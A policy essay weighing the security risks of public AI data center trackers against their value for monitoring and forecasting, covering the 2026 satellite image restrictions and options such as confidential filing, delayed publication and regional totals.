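The best argument against public maps is that a free list of sites could save a lot of work for attackers who have no intelligence service, such as armed groups, criminal gangs and lone saboteurs. This argument is hard to test because there is little public evidence about how such attackers would choose a data center.

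The addresses of large American data centers are rarely much of a secret. Zoning files usually list them before construction starts, and a campus with its own substation is obvious to anyone living nearby. PNNL, a US government laboratory, publishes a free atlas of data centers, so at least one part of the government apparently doesn't consider the locations too dangerous to release.

Trackers add more to the risk when they rank and label the sites. Someone with a grudge against an AI developer could use Epoch AI's free database to find the largest site that the developer probably uses. Charging for the data, as Cleanview does, might deter a vandal but not a well-funded group.

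Publication would reveal more about small sites, which can be hard to recognise from outside, but Epoch AI's database mostly leaves these out.

### Which facts are sensitive?

| Fact | Use to an attacker | Could an outsider find it anyway? | What trackers publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A place to aim at or visit | Usually, if the site is large | Epoch AI and PNNL publish it free |
| Total power | A way to rank targets | Roughly, from the cooling equipment | Epoch AI publishes estimates, Cleanview sells capacity figures, and PNNL's atlas has none |
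| Internal layout | Where the machines and weak points are | Partly, from blueprints in permits or images taken before the roof goes on | Epoch AI labels the equipment outside |
| Developer whose models run there | A motive, and a place to look for weights | Sometimes, from contracts and filings | Epoch AI names likely users and marks some as speculative |

Companies have the strongest case for keeping a data center's internal layout secret, because it would be very useful to a thief and forecasters and local residents have little need for it. The layout is more likely to leak from a permit office than from a tracker.

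The developer's name is the hardest detail to decide whether to publish. Iran's stated reason for attacking Amazon suggests that a site's customers can make it a target. But anyone monitoring AI compute needs to know who uses a site, and companies sometimes publish this themselves, as TeraWulf did with its lease to Anthropic in Kentucky. It is hard to argue that security requires keeping a name from a county if companies are willing to give it to shareholders.

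If Epoch AI guesses wrong about who uses a building, an attacker could target it because of a developer that was never there. Labeling the guess "speculative" helps careful readers, but an attacker might ignore the label.

### What happened to satellite images in 2026

The restrictions on satellite images in 2026 covered war zones, not data centers as a category. The most important came from Planet Labs, an American company whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land every day. It introduced the first on 6 March, five days after the drones hit Amazon's sites.

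| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet holds back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for four days |
| 11 March | Planet extends the delay to 14 days and adds all of Iran |
| 4 April | Planet withholds images indefinitely, going back to 8 or 9 March, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Early July | Planet restores access |
| 13 July | The European Union delays Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours |
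| Late November | News outlets report that Planet is restricting Middle East images at Washington's request |

Shakil (2026) reported that the April decision followed a request from the US government. According to The Jerusalem Post, Planet expected the restriction to last until the conflict ended, but SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that the company had restored its images. The restrictions described in Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) also cover Gaza and southern Lebanon. It is unclear whether these restrictions were new or had partly continued since the spring.

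US law lets the government order satellite companies to withhold images, but as of May it had never formally used this power, known as "shutter control". Planet said Washington had asked all imagery providers to withhold images voluntarily, but its competitor Vantor told CJR that it had received no explicit request. Vantor has its own wartime controls, and told The Spokesman-Review that no government had mandated them (*Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*).

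These limits affected anyone tracking data centers in the Gulf. The March restrictions covered the UAE, where Khazna is building its AI site in Ajman. Outside researchers could still follow the construction in free Sentinel-2 images, as the Federation of American Scientists had done. To count cooling fans, they would have needed sharper images from another supplier, such as France's Airbus.

Delaying the release of images works best for protecting targets that move. Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he wasn't sure an indefinite one did. A data center doesn't move, so a year-old image shows its location as well as a new one. A delay could still keep an attacker from seeing whether a strike had worked or how far repairs had progressed.

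The European delay was much narrower. The annex to the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) gives five corner points for the area, although Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* reported that the exact boundary was unpublished. The points appear to enclose only open sea, so no data center on land would fall inside them. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) described the delay more broadly as covering the Gulf. The US asked for the delay on 26 May, and the EU took nearly seven weeks to approve it.

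### Filing, delay or totals

Governments have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Companies could file site details confidentially, trackers or officials could publish them after a delay, or a government could publish only regional totals.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Value for monitoring | Value for forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | All site details, unless someone leaks them | High for the government that holds the file, none for outsiders | Depends on what the government publishes |
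| Delayed publication | Recent construction and damage | High if the delay is a few weeks, low if it outlasts construction | Falls as the delay grows |
| Regional totals | Individual sites, unless one dominates the region | Low, since nobody can check a single site against a total | Good for national demand, poor for a local grid |

Confidential filing limits monitoring the least, because officials can compare a declaration with satellite images and send inspectors. But researchers and other governments would have to trust those officials, and residents would learn nothing. The file would also attract spies, since it would contain exact figures for what trackers now estimate.

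Delayed figures understate the current total because AI compute keeps growing. If it doubles every nine months, a two-week delay makes the total less than 4% too low, which is negligible compared with the other errors in these estimates. A three-month delay makes it about 21% too low, and a one-year delay about 60%. Forecasters can partly correct for this by extending the trend, but they would be late to notice a slowdown. A long delay also defeats one purpose of monitoring, because inspectors want to see a building before its roof goes on. Delaying publication protects a location only until the data comes out, and the building may stand for decades.

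Regional totals suit forecasters who need to know how much electricity a country's data centers will use. Trackers could also use them to estimate how much they are missing. If a government reported 5 gigawatts of IT power at AI data centers in a region where trackers had found 3, the trackers' coverage there would be 60%. But a total does little to protect a site that accounts for most of it, as Amazon's New Carlisle campus probably would in Indiana.

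The EU already combines confidential filing with published totals, and the US plans to do the same with Form EIA-872. A government could go further and handle each fact according to its sensitivity. It could publish a large site's location, owner and approximate power, collect information about the chips and users confidentially, and leave the floor plan with the company. A utility could then see whether two requests for power came from the same owner, but researchers would still have to guess which developer's models ran at a site unless the companies disclosed it.
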